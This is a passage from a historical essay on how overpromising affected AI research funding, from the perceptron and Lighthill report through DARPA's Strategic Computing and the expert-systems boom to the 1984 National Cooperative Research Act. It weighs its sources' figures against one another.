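Some of this would have happened without ALPAC. Nelson reported that the agencies had grown pessimistic and had been reducing their spending for four or five years, and Georgetown University's project received nothing after 1963. But the committee's figures suggest the retreat was only partial. The NSF grants it listed total about $650,000 for 1961 and about $1.5 million for 1964, though some of that money went to linguistics. ALPAC probably made this partial decline general.

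In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the committee's verdict was not strictly justified but called the cut "timely" because the ideas behind the existing programmes were largely exhausted. Georgetown's director, Ross Macdonald, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. He then predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive in four or five years, about the same timescale Georgetown had promised in 1954.

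### The perceptron

The Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, to build a machine that learned from examples. The Navy announced the machine in 1958. Newspapers told readers to expect a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence, and an Oklahoma paper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks".

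Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He could be careful about his claims, as when he said in 1960 that he was interested in duplicating human learning "if it is possible to do so" (reprinted among the poems about him in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron*, 2025). But he had also predicted that perceptrons might eventually make decisions and translate languages, and the Navy, which funded the project, wanted the attention. Marshall Yovits, who handled that funding, told Olazaran that government agencies need press releases to keep public support (*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991).

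The machine was fairly simple. A 20 by 20 grid of light sensors captured a picture, and wires ran more or less at random from the sensors to a set of association units. Each of these added up the signals it received and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The association units fed a response unit, which did the same sum and gave the answer, such as "square" or "not square". Each connection to the response unit had a weight, a number that set how much its signal counted. If the machine answered "not square" when shown a square, the training procedure raised the weights of the association units that were on at the time. If it answered "square" when there wasn't one, the procedure lowered them. Training changed only this one layer of weights, which is why people call the machine a single-layer network.

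Rosenblatt claimed that the procedure would arrive at correct weights after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), didn't believe it at first, but it was true as long as correct weights existed.

For some tasks they don't. Suppose two sensors connect directly to a response unit, which should switch on when exactly one of them sees light. Logicians call this exclusive-or. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*, so that the unit switches on only if its total is more than *t*. The four possible cases require the following:

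- Neither sensor is lit, so the total is 0 and the unit must stay off. Therefore *t* is at least 0.
- Only the first is lit and the unit must switch on, so *a* is more than *t*.
- Only the second is lit and the unit must switch on, so *b* is more than *t*.
- Both are lit and the unit must stay off, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also more than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can therefore satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

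An association unit in between solves the problem if it switches on only when both sensors are lit. If each sensor has a weight of 1, the extra unit has a weight of −2 and the threshold is 0.5, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. But this works only because one unit is connected to both sensors. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs a unit connected to more and more points as the picture grows. The perceptron had been attractive because it built a judgement out of many small local ones, which it couldn't do for these tasks.

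A network with several layers of adjustable weights might form the units it needed by itself, but nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed, but did not prove, that extending the perceptron this way would be "sterile". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had attacked the simplest kind of perceptron, and that the potential of the other kinds was "still mostly unexplored".

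Money was one reason for writing the book. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and didn't seem to be getting anywhere. Papert later wrote of funding and energy going to waste. Both belonged to the rival school of symbolic AI, whose programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. By then symbolic AI had the support of the Pentagon's DARPA, which had much more to spend than Rosenblatt's backers and wasn't interested in neural networks.

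Two of the main neural network groups, at the Stanford Research Institute and under Bernard Widrow, had given up the approach before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out, so the dates don't support Minsky's suggestion that the book ended neural network research. The Navy kept paying for small projects of Rosenblatt's but refused to fund the large perceptrons he wanted to build, partly because it tended to avoid large projects and partly because its officials doubted that the machines would be useful. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the story of a decisive proof against neural networks took hold because symbolic AI already had the institutions and the money. By the early 1980s, according to Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks.

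Olazaran's account of the funding is convincing, though his general theory is less so. He holds that one side's technical superiority can never explain how a scientific dispute ends, because people decide which side was superior only by ending the dispute. But the training problem was real regardless of who had the funding, and Widrow and the Stanford group ran into it before Minsky and Papert published anything.

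The money moved to Simon's school, which was no more sober in its claims, and this suggests that exaggeration was not the reason for the move. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, much as Rosenblatt had disowned his headlines. A researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot featured in the same article, said the article contained a lot of rubbish but "We got a lot of notoriety from it!"

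### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician, for a personal review of AI. It published the result in 1973, together with comments by several other scientists. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories:

- *A*, for advanced automation, covered practical machines, such as those that read printed characters or guide missiles.
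- *C*, for research on the central nervous system, covered computer models of the brain and of behaviour.
- *B* stood for "bridge", and also for "building robots". It covered work meant to join the other two in a general science of intelligent machines.

Lighthill approved of the aims of A and C, which had some successes, but thought B had failed. He wrote that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of "the major impact that was then promised". He expected that within 25 years A would be ordinary engineering, C would belong to psychology and biology, and people would have given up B.

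His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs worked by trying out possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows far faster than the problem does. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, a program that examines every sequence of six moves has to consider 30⁶, or 729 million, and looking two moves further ahead multiplies that by 900. A programmer can reduce the number by specifying which moves are worth considering, but that takes detailed knowledge of chess, which doesn't help with other problems. Lighthill concluded that methods that worked on toy problems would not become general methods, and that the successes in category A had come from putting a lot of specialised knowledge into narrow programs.

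Donald Michie, who ran the most important British AI laboratory, at Edinburgh, wrote one of the comments published with the report. In May 1973 he, John McCarthy of Stanford University and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, on the motion that "the general purpose robot is a mirage". Michie defended the robots, one of which, his laboratory's Freddy, could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. McCarthy answered in print that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning". He also objected to the report's three categories, because he thought problem-solving was a subject in its own right, whether or not it led to a product or explained a brain.

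McCarthy's first point, that researchers had noticed the combinatorial explosion, is true but doesn't answer Lighthill's complaint that they hadn't found a general way round it. McCarthy's second point is better, because if you define a field as a bridge between two others, you will naturally find that it has no results of its own.

After the report, the government ended its support for AI in most British universities. Research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

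Besides the broken promises, the council had another motive for the cut, because it was dealing with bitter quarrels inside the Edinburgh department. Haigh, drawing on work by the historian Jon Agar, writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, Lighthill supplied the reasons for a decision that officials already wanted to make.

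In Agar's reading, the promises were still partly to blame. According to Haigh, Agar shows that AI researchers had blurred the line between particular programs and general intelligence, which made narrow results sound like steps towards something much larger. This also made their work easy to attack, because a critic had only to ask what a program that stacked blocks had to do with thinking. If researchers had described the field more modestly, the council might not have found a respectable case against Michie.

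### DARPA and the speech programme

In the 1960s DARPA was the main funder of AI in the United States. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in "funding people, not projects". DARPA gave large sums to well-connected groups at MIT and Stanford without competitive review and without requiring them to promise any particular result.

In the best-known account of how this went wrong, Moravec said that his colleagues promised DARPA far too much and delivered much less. They felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Eventually, Moravec said, some people at DARPA decided that the researchers were "going to be taught a lesson", and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

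This is one researcher's recollection, and part of it is second-hand, since he was reporting what people at DARPA had said. The mechanism is plausible, but to check the account one would have to read a laboratory's successive proposals and see whether the promises grew.

The speech-understanding programme seems to be the case that fits best. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year effort to build systems that could recognise spoken sentences from a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. Harpy, one of two systems built at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals, largely because its designers had built in information about which sentences a speaker might say. It compared the sound only with those sentences, so it could not recognise sentences that put the words in a different order.

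DARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, and believed the researchers had promised one. Officials felt duped and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Accounts usually date the cancellation to 1974, but the laboratories gave their final demonstrations in 1976. Perhaps DARPA decided in 1974 not to renew the work and let the existing programme run out.

Whether anyone broke a promise depends on which promise you mean. The stated goals were a limited vocabulary and a reasonable speed, and Harpy came close to meeting them. They didn't require a machine that a pilot could talk to freely in a noisy cockpit. Either the researchers encouraged the hope for such a machine in conversation, or DARPA's officials came up with it themselves, and the stated goals can't show which. The work was still useful, because commercial speech recognition later used methods that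 the Carnegie Mellon team had developed.

Meanwhile, the Mansfield Amendment had barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct connection to a military need. Its supporters worried, during the Vietnam War, that the armed forces had too much power over universities, and they were not targeting AI. Haigh dates the law to 1973, but Olazaran places it in the Pentagon's budget for 1970. The earlier date must be right, because a Cornell colleague called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment" in July 1971, at a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in a boating accident. The colleague said that Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow".

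From then on, a laboratory that wanted DARPA's money had to name a military use. This would have hurt researchers who had never exaggerated. It may also have encouraged exaggeration, since someone who wanted to study how machines understand speech now had a good reason to say the work would help military pilots.

### Was there a winter at all?

Haigh thinks that the first AI winter is a myth. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computer scientists' society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The whole society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing can't fully explain the increase. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily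 more common in books during the 1970s.

Haigh suggests that the myth comes from who wrote the history. DARPA's large informal contracts went to a handful of laboratories, whose staff later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Garvey (2018) also notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders wrote most of the histories.

SIGART's membership figures don't show that funding held up, because a student could join without a grant and a researcher who had lost one could stay. Haigh himself calls the figures a first step. But a winter is supposed to be a loss of interest as well as money, and the figures are strong evidence that interest didn't fall. It seems that in the 1970s a few rich laboratories and most British departments lost money while the field as a whole grew quickly.

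### How much of the cutting does overpromising explain?

A funding cut that follows a broken promise is a distortion only to the extent that it goes further than an accurate account of the technology would have justified. If an inflated claim has doubled a budget, halving that budget corrects the error.

The clearest example is computational linguistics after ALPAC. Funding agencies had relied on inflated claims for machine translation. They then received an accurate account that recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on linguistics, but they cut linguistics funding anyway. The most likely reason is that linguistics had become associated with a failed promise, although science funding was tightening generally and may account for some of the cut. Pierce's figure is an upper limit on the funding lost each year, but we can't know what the research would have found. The cut to machine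 translation itself was mostly a correction, since the systems were poor and there were plenty of translators.

Overpromising explains much less of what happened to perceptrons. The publicity annoyed Rosenblatt's rivals and probably helped provoke Minsky and Papert's book. But the Navy had its own doubts about the machines, DARPA preferred symbolic AI, and the Mansfield Amendment would have made Rosenblatt's position difficult anyway. The setback to AI was probably much smaller than it looks today, when AI systems are neural networks with many layers. Researchers in 1970 had neither a practical way to train such networks nor computers that could have run large ones. More money might have brought the training method forward by some years without improving the computers.

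In Britain, overpromising explains the loss of research funding better in some places than in others. Edinburgh might well have lost money over its quarrels even if nobody had ever promised a thinking machine. Other departments had no part in those quarrels and lost their support after a report that compared the whole field's results with its promises. Overpromising is a better explanation for their losses, unless the government just wanted to save money.

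The effects of the law and the disappointment are hardest to separate in DARPA's cuts, because the two came within a few years of each other. Computer graphics is a possible comparison. Its researchers also depended on DARPA and were subject to the law, but Haigh says their optimistic forecasts eventually came true. If DARPA cut graphics about as much as AI, the law was probably to blame. If it cut AI much more, that would considerably strengthen Moravec's account.

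## What did the expert-systems boom do to research?

AI researchers won back government money in the 1980s by promising expert systems, which sounded more modest than a thinking machine. An expert system is a program that reaches decisions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists, so it needs only the knowledge of one kind of chemist or doctor. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and former student of Herbert Simon, led the team behind Dendral, which most people regard as the first expert system. It worked out which molecule had produced a given set of laboratory measurements. After presenting Dendral in 1968, Feigenbaum argued that a program's success depended mainly on the quantity and quality of its expert knowledge. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the Pentagon programme that tried to exploit this idea, describes how enthusiasm for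 it spread through AI and into business.

### How an expert system reaches a decision

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose a heating company wants a program that diagnoses faults, and its best engineer supplies three rules:

1. If the boiler is running and the radiators are cold, the water isn't circulating.
2. If the water isn't circulating and the pump is silent, the pump has failed.
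3. If the pump has failed and is more than ten years old, replace it instead of repairing it.

A customer has a running boiler, cold radiators and a silent, twelve-year-old pump. The engine can start only with rule 1, because the initial facts don't include whether the water is circulating. Rule 1 supplies that fact, which lets the engine apply rule 2 and then rule 3, and recommend a new pump. It could also work backwards from the question of whether to replace the pump, looking for the facts that would answer it. Either way, it can list the rules it used so the engineer can check its reasoning.

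The next customer reports the same symptoms and has an equally old pump, but the only fault is a blown fuse. The program recommends a new pump again, because none of its rules covers electricity. A human engineer would think of the fuse without being told. The company can add a condition to rule 2 that the pump must have power. But its existing fault reports don't include whether the pump had power, so the program can no longer diagnose a failed pump from any of them.

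Surprises like this become more common as rules are added. Three rules form three pairs that might interact, and 3,500 rules form more than six million. Most of these pairs don't interact, but anyone who changes a rule has to find out which ones do.

Collecting the rules was slow too. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineers traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the specialist. Mycin, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules.

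Sometimes no single specialist knew enough. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a Xerox project to help engineers design the part of a copier that moves the paper. The team found the knowledge scattered among many people, some of whom could produce plausible designs but couldn't tell whether the designs would work.

Mycin's rules connected symptoms with diseases, but the program had no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it had no other way to diagnose a case that fell outside the rules. Programmers call this weakness brittleness, and Feigenbaum eventually conceded that the first generation of expert systems had it.

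### XCON

The favourite success story of the boom was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1978. DEC's VAX computers typically had about 90 components each. XCON checked each customer's order, worked out which parts were missing or wrong, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. DEC had already failed three times to automate the job.

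According to Haigh, the first release of XCON had 480 rules. Bobrow and colleagues give about 750 for the prototype that DEC tested in early 1980, so the counts may refer to different versions. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, XCON had about 3,500 rules and could configure more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. About half of the added rules corrected or refined what it already did, and the rest covered new kinds of computer or new tasks, such as laying out cables.

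DEC nearly cancelled XCON, its best example of an expert system, three times. Bobrow and colleagues blame the term "expert system", which led people at DEC to expect an instant expert, while the prototype kept making mistakes, as a new employee would.

Accounts differ on how much XCON saved. Roland and Shiman report that DEC put it at $40 million a year by the middle of the decade. Haigh gives more than $40 million a year, but for XCON and a related system together. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* both give $25 million a year for XCON. These figures are compatible if XCON alone saved about $25 million and the related system saved most of the rest. Some retellings spread the $40 million over six years, but that is less than $7 million a year and doesn't fit the other figures. The estimates seem to come from DEC, which was best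 placed to know the savings but also had a reason to promote XCON as a success.

By 1989, according to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. If each cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, the total would have been about $9 million, so the savings from XCON very probably still outweighed the cost.

The claim that other companies could expect the same went beyond the evidence. Time notes that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that they could judge the technology by. It was also an unusually easy case. DEC had a database of its parts and, by Middlesex University's count, had put 80,000 orders through the system by 1986. Mistakes were found quickly, because a computer with a missing part doesn't work. Even so, XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep working.

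Some people in the field gave specific warnings at the time. Bobrow and colleagues, who thought XCON was a real success, warned in 1986 that wanting an expert system did not mean anyone could build one. Their examples included a manager who wants a program that makes money on the stock market.

### How the promise reached government budgets

In the early 1980s Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers around AI, partly because it wanted machine translation. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless their government spent heavily on expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". At the time, he was also turning his own expert systems into commercial products.

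Haigh calls this campaign hugely successful. Britain, which had cut support for AI after the Lighthill report, launched the Alvey programme, and Europe set up a joint research programme called ESPRIT. But Haigh also links these programmes to a wider belief that computing would soon matter more to a country than its factories, so expert systems were probably only part of the reason for them.

The Japanese threat turned out to be smaller than claimed. Roland and Shiman write that the Fifth Generation project did a good deal for computing in Japan, but that America's lead in AI and software grew over the following decade. This outcome alone doesn't show that Feigenbaum's warning was inflated, since Japanese firms had beaten American ones in other industries. But his evidence about AI consisted largely of Japan's plans, which showed only what its government hoped to build. Japan's engineers would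 have faced the same problems with rules as everyone else.

The American response included Strategic Computing, which DARPA began in 1983. Robert Kahn, the head of its computing office, had drafted a plan in 1982. He wanted to build up computing research in general and see what it made possible. But Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for things they could use. So the final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), featured an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It described "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack over long distances. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million.

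Some of these promises were inflated when DARPA made them. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would apply 12,000 a second. Faster computers might reach that speed, but people had to write the rules. Writing 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years at Mycin's pace and about 600 at XCON's. Researchers were still looking for a way to automate that work.

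DARPA also wanted what Roland and Shiman call a generic expert system, a program that could take in any specialist's knowledge and apply it. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, thought the phrase was a contradiction in terms.

The targets for the vehicle were an unusually clear case of inflation. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and later recalled that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and Kelly settled for a schedule that they still thought was too hard. He believed that difficult targets would advance the research and wasn't trying to fool anyone.

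Congress relied on the promised applications, or at least Cooper was sure that it would not fund the programme without them. It is harder to say what would have happened if DARPA had been more candid. Kahn had his plan before the sales campaign began, and the Reagan administration wanted to spend more on military research anyway. Roland and Shiman think it futile to guess whether the programme would have existed without Japan. If DARPA had described the programme accurately, it would probably have been closer to Kahn's version, with a smaller budget and no promise of a robot scout.

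### What DARPA got for a billion dollars

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. It chose two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the generic expert system. Feigenbaum had co-founded Teknowledge. He also sat on IntelliCorp's board and held a large block of its stock.

Neither company succeeded. Teknowledge's program, ABE, was late and could not combine the abilities it was supposed to. At IntelliCorp, researchers concentrated on their own parts, and nobody made the parts work together. Both companies went back to building custom systems for one client at a time. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that existing expert-system technology "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

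The vehicle did better than its reputation suggests. In May 1985 it drove about a kilometre along a paved road in just under 18 minutes. The rules allowed it to drive without using its camera for up to a quarter of the way, but it needed to do so for only about a seventh. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country by a route it had planned itself. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than DARPA required, and steered round plastic dustbins.

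But the vision system depended heavily on conditions. Shadows, dirt tracked onto the road, and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac all disrupted it. No single method of following a road worked everywhere. One relied on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves.

Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to prepare for a public demonstration every few months, so it chose methods that would get it through the next one. A program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, and its developers couldn't test it in a car park. University researchers had expected to try out their own ideas on the vehicle, but the company's engineers seldom had time to help them.

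This was an example of the promise-requirement cycle. Cooper promised Congress a vehicle, and DARPA turned the promise into a series of milestones, which narrowed the research. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled technology it was supposed to advance.

The day after the successful demonstration in November 1987, a review panel visited the test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told DARPA that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA soon dropped the milestones, and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

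Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built a vehicle called Navlab out of a Chevrolet van. The university had offered DARPA two such vans for less than $1.2 million. In early tests Navlab moved at ten centimetres a second with graduate students on board, and its builders could try risky ideas because no one was inviting the press. They kept improving it after DARPA cancelled Martin's vehicle, and by 1995 there were five Navlabs, one of which had reached 62 miles an hour on a highway.

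Navlab is the closest comparison for judging the effect of the promises, because the same agency funded it at about the same time to solve much the same problem. The comparison is imperfect because the later Navlabs benefited from years more work and better computers, and because Navlab's funding came from the programme that had won support through the bigger promises.

Expert systems built for a single job often worked. One that tracked the readiness of the Navy's Pacific ships did in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. Naval officers tested it with real data and told the developers what to fix. Another program, DART, helped the military plan its logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that DART alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI in its Strategic Computing program, but they don't show a calculation, so the claim mainly suggests that the military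 found DART very useful.

Speech recognition met its goals. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. They relied heavily on statistics. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but a program could learn from a large record of speech, without anyone interviewing a specialist, that "turn right" is common and "turn write" is very rare.

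Research on expert systems received a small share of the money. DARPA's computing office spent $3.6 million on it in 1986 and $5.2 million in 1988, about 4 percent of Strategic Computing's budget in each year. The military applications paid for some further expert systems, but much of the money went to faster computers, chips and equipment for universities. DARPA estimated that the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates by late 1988. A promise about machine experts had raised the money, but most of it went to other things, many of them useful, so the $1 billion is a very poor measure of what the inflated claims cost.

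### Cyc

The most ambitious project of the period, Cyc, tried to fix the brittleness of expert systems. Its creator, Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, planned to encode by hand an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, the kind that makes a heating engineer think of the fuse. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would know enough to learn everything else by reading books and newspapers.

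Cyc began in 1983 at MCC, a consortium that American companies formed to meet the Japanese challenge. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from it. Those figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone. Four hundred people would have put in Lenat's 2,000 person-years by 1988, but the project was still unfinished when it moved to a private company in 1994. And $500 million over those eleven years is about $45 million a year, roughly twice what Strategic Computing spent on all its AI research in 1987. The figures more likely describe the whole consortium, which had other projects, so Cyc itself probably cost far less.

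Cyc now has about 30 million rules, and a company still develops and licenses it. Lenat could estimate how long it would take to type in an encyclopedia, but his forecast was inflated because he had no evidence that a program with that much knowledge would start learning by itself.

### Why the boom ended

In 1984, at the annual meeting of American AI researchers, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who designed XCON) introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". He spoke of a "deep unease" about expectations and described a worst case for five years later, which he thought unlikely. DARPA's vehicles would fail to roll, Japan's project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

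Haigh slightly overstates the decline when he writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived, though much reduced, and Strategic Computing had its largest budget in 1988. But interest in AI did collapse. In a large collection of English texts, the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak in the 1980s, and "expert systems" declined even faster.

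Cheaper computers are a common explanation for the end of the boom, but they explain only why the hardware companies got into trouble. Two companies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive machines designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. The market for these machines collapsed when ordinary workstations became more powerful than they were. Customers must have lost interest in expert systems for some other reason, because cheaper computers should have made those systems more attractive.

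Government budget cuts are another possible cause. In December 1985 Congress passed a law that forced automatic cuts to reduce the deficit, and DARPA's computing offices lost almost a third of their Strategic Computing money for 1986. But the programme's AI funding fell by only 8 percent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, while research on new computer designs lost more than a third. The AI budget then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

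The serious cuts to AI came afterwards, when overall funding for Strategic Computing was recovering. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He had argued that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming and not to any general principle of intelligence. On his first trip to the west coast, he gave each contractor fifteen minutes to justify their funding. The agency's spending on AI and robotics, including its older programmes, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

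So what happened to AI at DARPA had little to do with the deficit law and much more to do with a new director, Schwartz, who had a low opinion of the field. His opinion was partly a reaction to hype, since he regarded Strategic Computing as something DARPA had sold to Congress during a panic about Japan. But his main objection was that AI needed new ideas, which he didn't think money could buy, and he could have reached that view without hearing any inflated promises.

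The best evidence on private companies is a telephone survey by Gill, published in MIS Quarterly. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and asked what had become of them by 1992. About a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse. The market for expert systems was an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion forecasters had expected.

Gill found that most of the systems had failed because users hadn't accepted them, their developers had left, nobody had managed the change from building them to maintaining them, or the company's priorities had shifted, rather than for technical or economic reasons. The survival figure of a third may be too high, because systems that had vanished were probably harder to trace by telephone. But plenty of ordinary business software also falls out of use within five years, and without a figure for that we can't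 tell how unusual expert systems were.

Gill's findings fit Haigh's explanation that most companies lacked the skills to use the technology. AI specialists were scarce, so their wages rose, and few firms could afford a maintenance team like DEC's. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories, reached the market at about the same time and won their inventors the highest prize in computing, but Oracle and other database companies flourished.

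A skills shortage and hype can both be to blame, and the two are closely connected. Sellers told companies they could replace scarce, expensive experts with a package of rules, but said much less about the new experts the rules would require, who were also scarce and expensive. If sellers had been honest about this, more of their customers would have been companies like DEC, which had one large, stable task that justified the expense.

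### Neural networks

The neglect of neural networks in the leading AI textbooks goes back to the perceptron controversy, so the expert-systems boom can't have started it. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely used, appeared in 1977, before XCON existed, and never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich's, in 1983, gave them two sentences, explaining that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had "met with any degree of success".

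The boom probably prolonged the dominance of symbolic AI. Haigh studied AI at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s and practised symbolic methods and expert systems there. People who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean something else. A student who wanted one of the well-paid jobs of the mid-1980s had good reason to learn about rule-based systems.

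Schwartz's time at DARPA suggests how a funder who didn't believe in expert systems would have spent the money. He planned to cut their budget from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, and he began funding neural network research. If DARPA had made the same switch in 1984, neural networks might have gained only a few million dollars a year, at a time when computers were still far too slow for what neural networks do now. The larger loss, which budgets don't show, was probably in people, since a generation of students learned that neural networks didn't work. The Navlab that reached 62 miles an hour used neural networks, which Roland and Shiman note Strategic Computing had discounted.

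## Did the expert-systems boom change the law?

Fear of Japan, which helped win funding for Strategic Computing, also came up when Congress loosened antitrust law. In October 1984 President Reagan signed the National Cooperative Research Act, which reduced the legal risk for rival companies doing research together. MCC, the consortium that housed Cyc, was among the Act's most active supporters. Claims about AI may therefore have helped the Act pass, but Congress had several other reasons for passing it.

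### Why rivals worried about doing research together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal *per se*, meaning that no benefit can excuse them. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In the early 1980s a company that lost a private antitrust suit had to pay three times the damage it had caused, plus the other side's legal fees. Executives could in principle go to prison for up to three years for violations.

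Joint research can help or harm competition. Suppose a new chipmaking method would cost 15 to develop and would be worth 10 to each of two rivals, because neither could stop the other from copying it. Neither will develop it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 7.5 and gains 10. Stockdale (1993), in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness*, counts this as one of the main benefits of joint research. If instead each company could keep the method secret and use it to take the other's customers, each would have a reason to hurry, and a joint project would let both slow down.

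Wright reports in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* that no court had ever held that joint research itself violated antitrust law. The Justice Department had announced in 1980 that the rule of reason applied to joint research. But there were very few cases to go by, and the Supreme Court had never overruled some old decisions that condemned other kinds of joint venture in sweeping terms.

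Research partners could also face legal trouble over the conditions they attached to their work. When Sylvania and General Electric each brought Kodak a new camera flash, Kodak made them promise not to tell other camera makers about it. Berkey, a competitor of Kodak's, sued it. Wright explains that such a condition can be unlawful even when the research is lawful, if it isn't reasonably related to the project's legitimate aims.

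### What the Act changed

The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1984) made three main changes:

- Courts had to judge joint research by whether it was reasonable, and could not treat it as illegal per se.
- Partners who registered their venture would pay only the actual damages, with interest and costs, if they later lost a lawsuit over something the registration covered. A competitor who proved a loss of $10 million would get about $10 million instead of $30 million.
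- A company that won such a case could recover its legal fees if the claim against it had been "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith".

Partners who wanted to register had 90 days from signing their agreement to tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they were and what kind of research they planned. The government then published a short notice, which didn't imply approval of the venture. Registration was voluntary, and the reasonableness test applied whether or not partners registered. The Act covered experiments and prototypes, but it did not protect partners who exchanged price information the research didn't require, or who agreed on how to make and sell their ordinary products.

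The first change mostly put existing law into a statute, but the cut in damages was new. Wright notes that the sponsors kept calling the bill a clarification, though that described only the first change.

The House passed its version by 417 votes to 0 in May 1984, and the Senate passed a similar one by 97 to 0 in July.

### MCC

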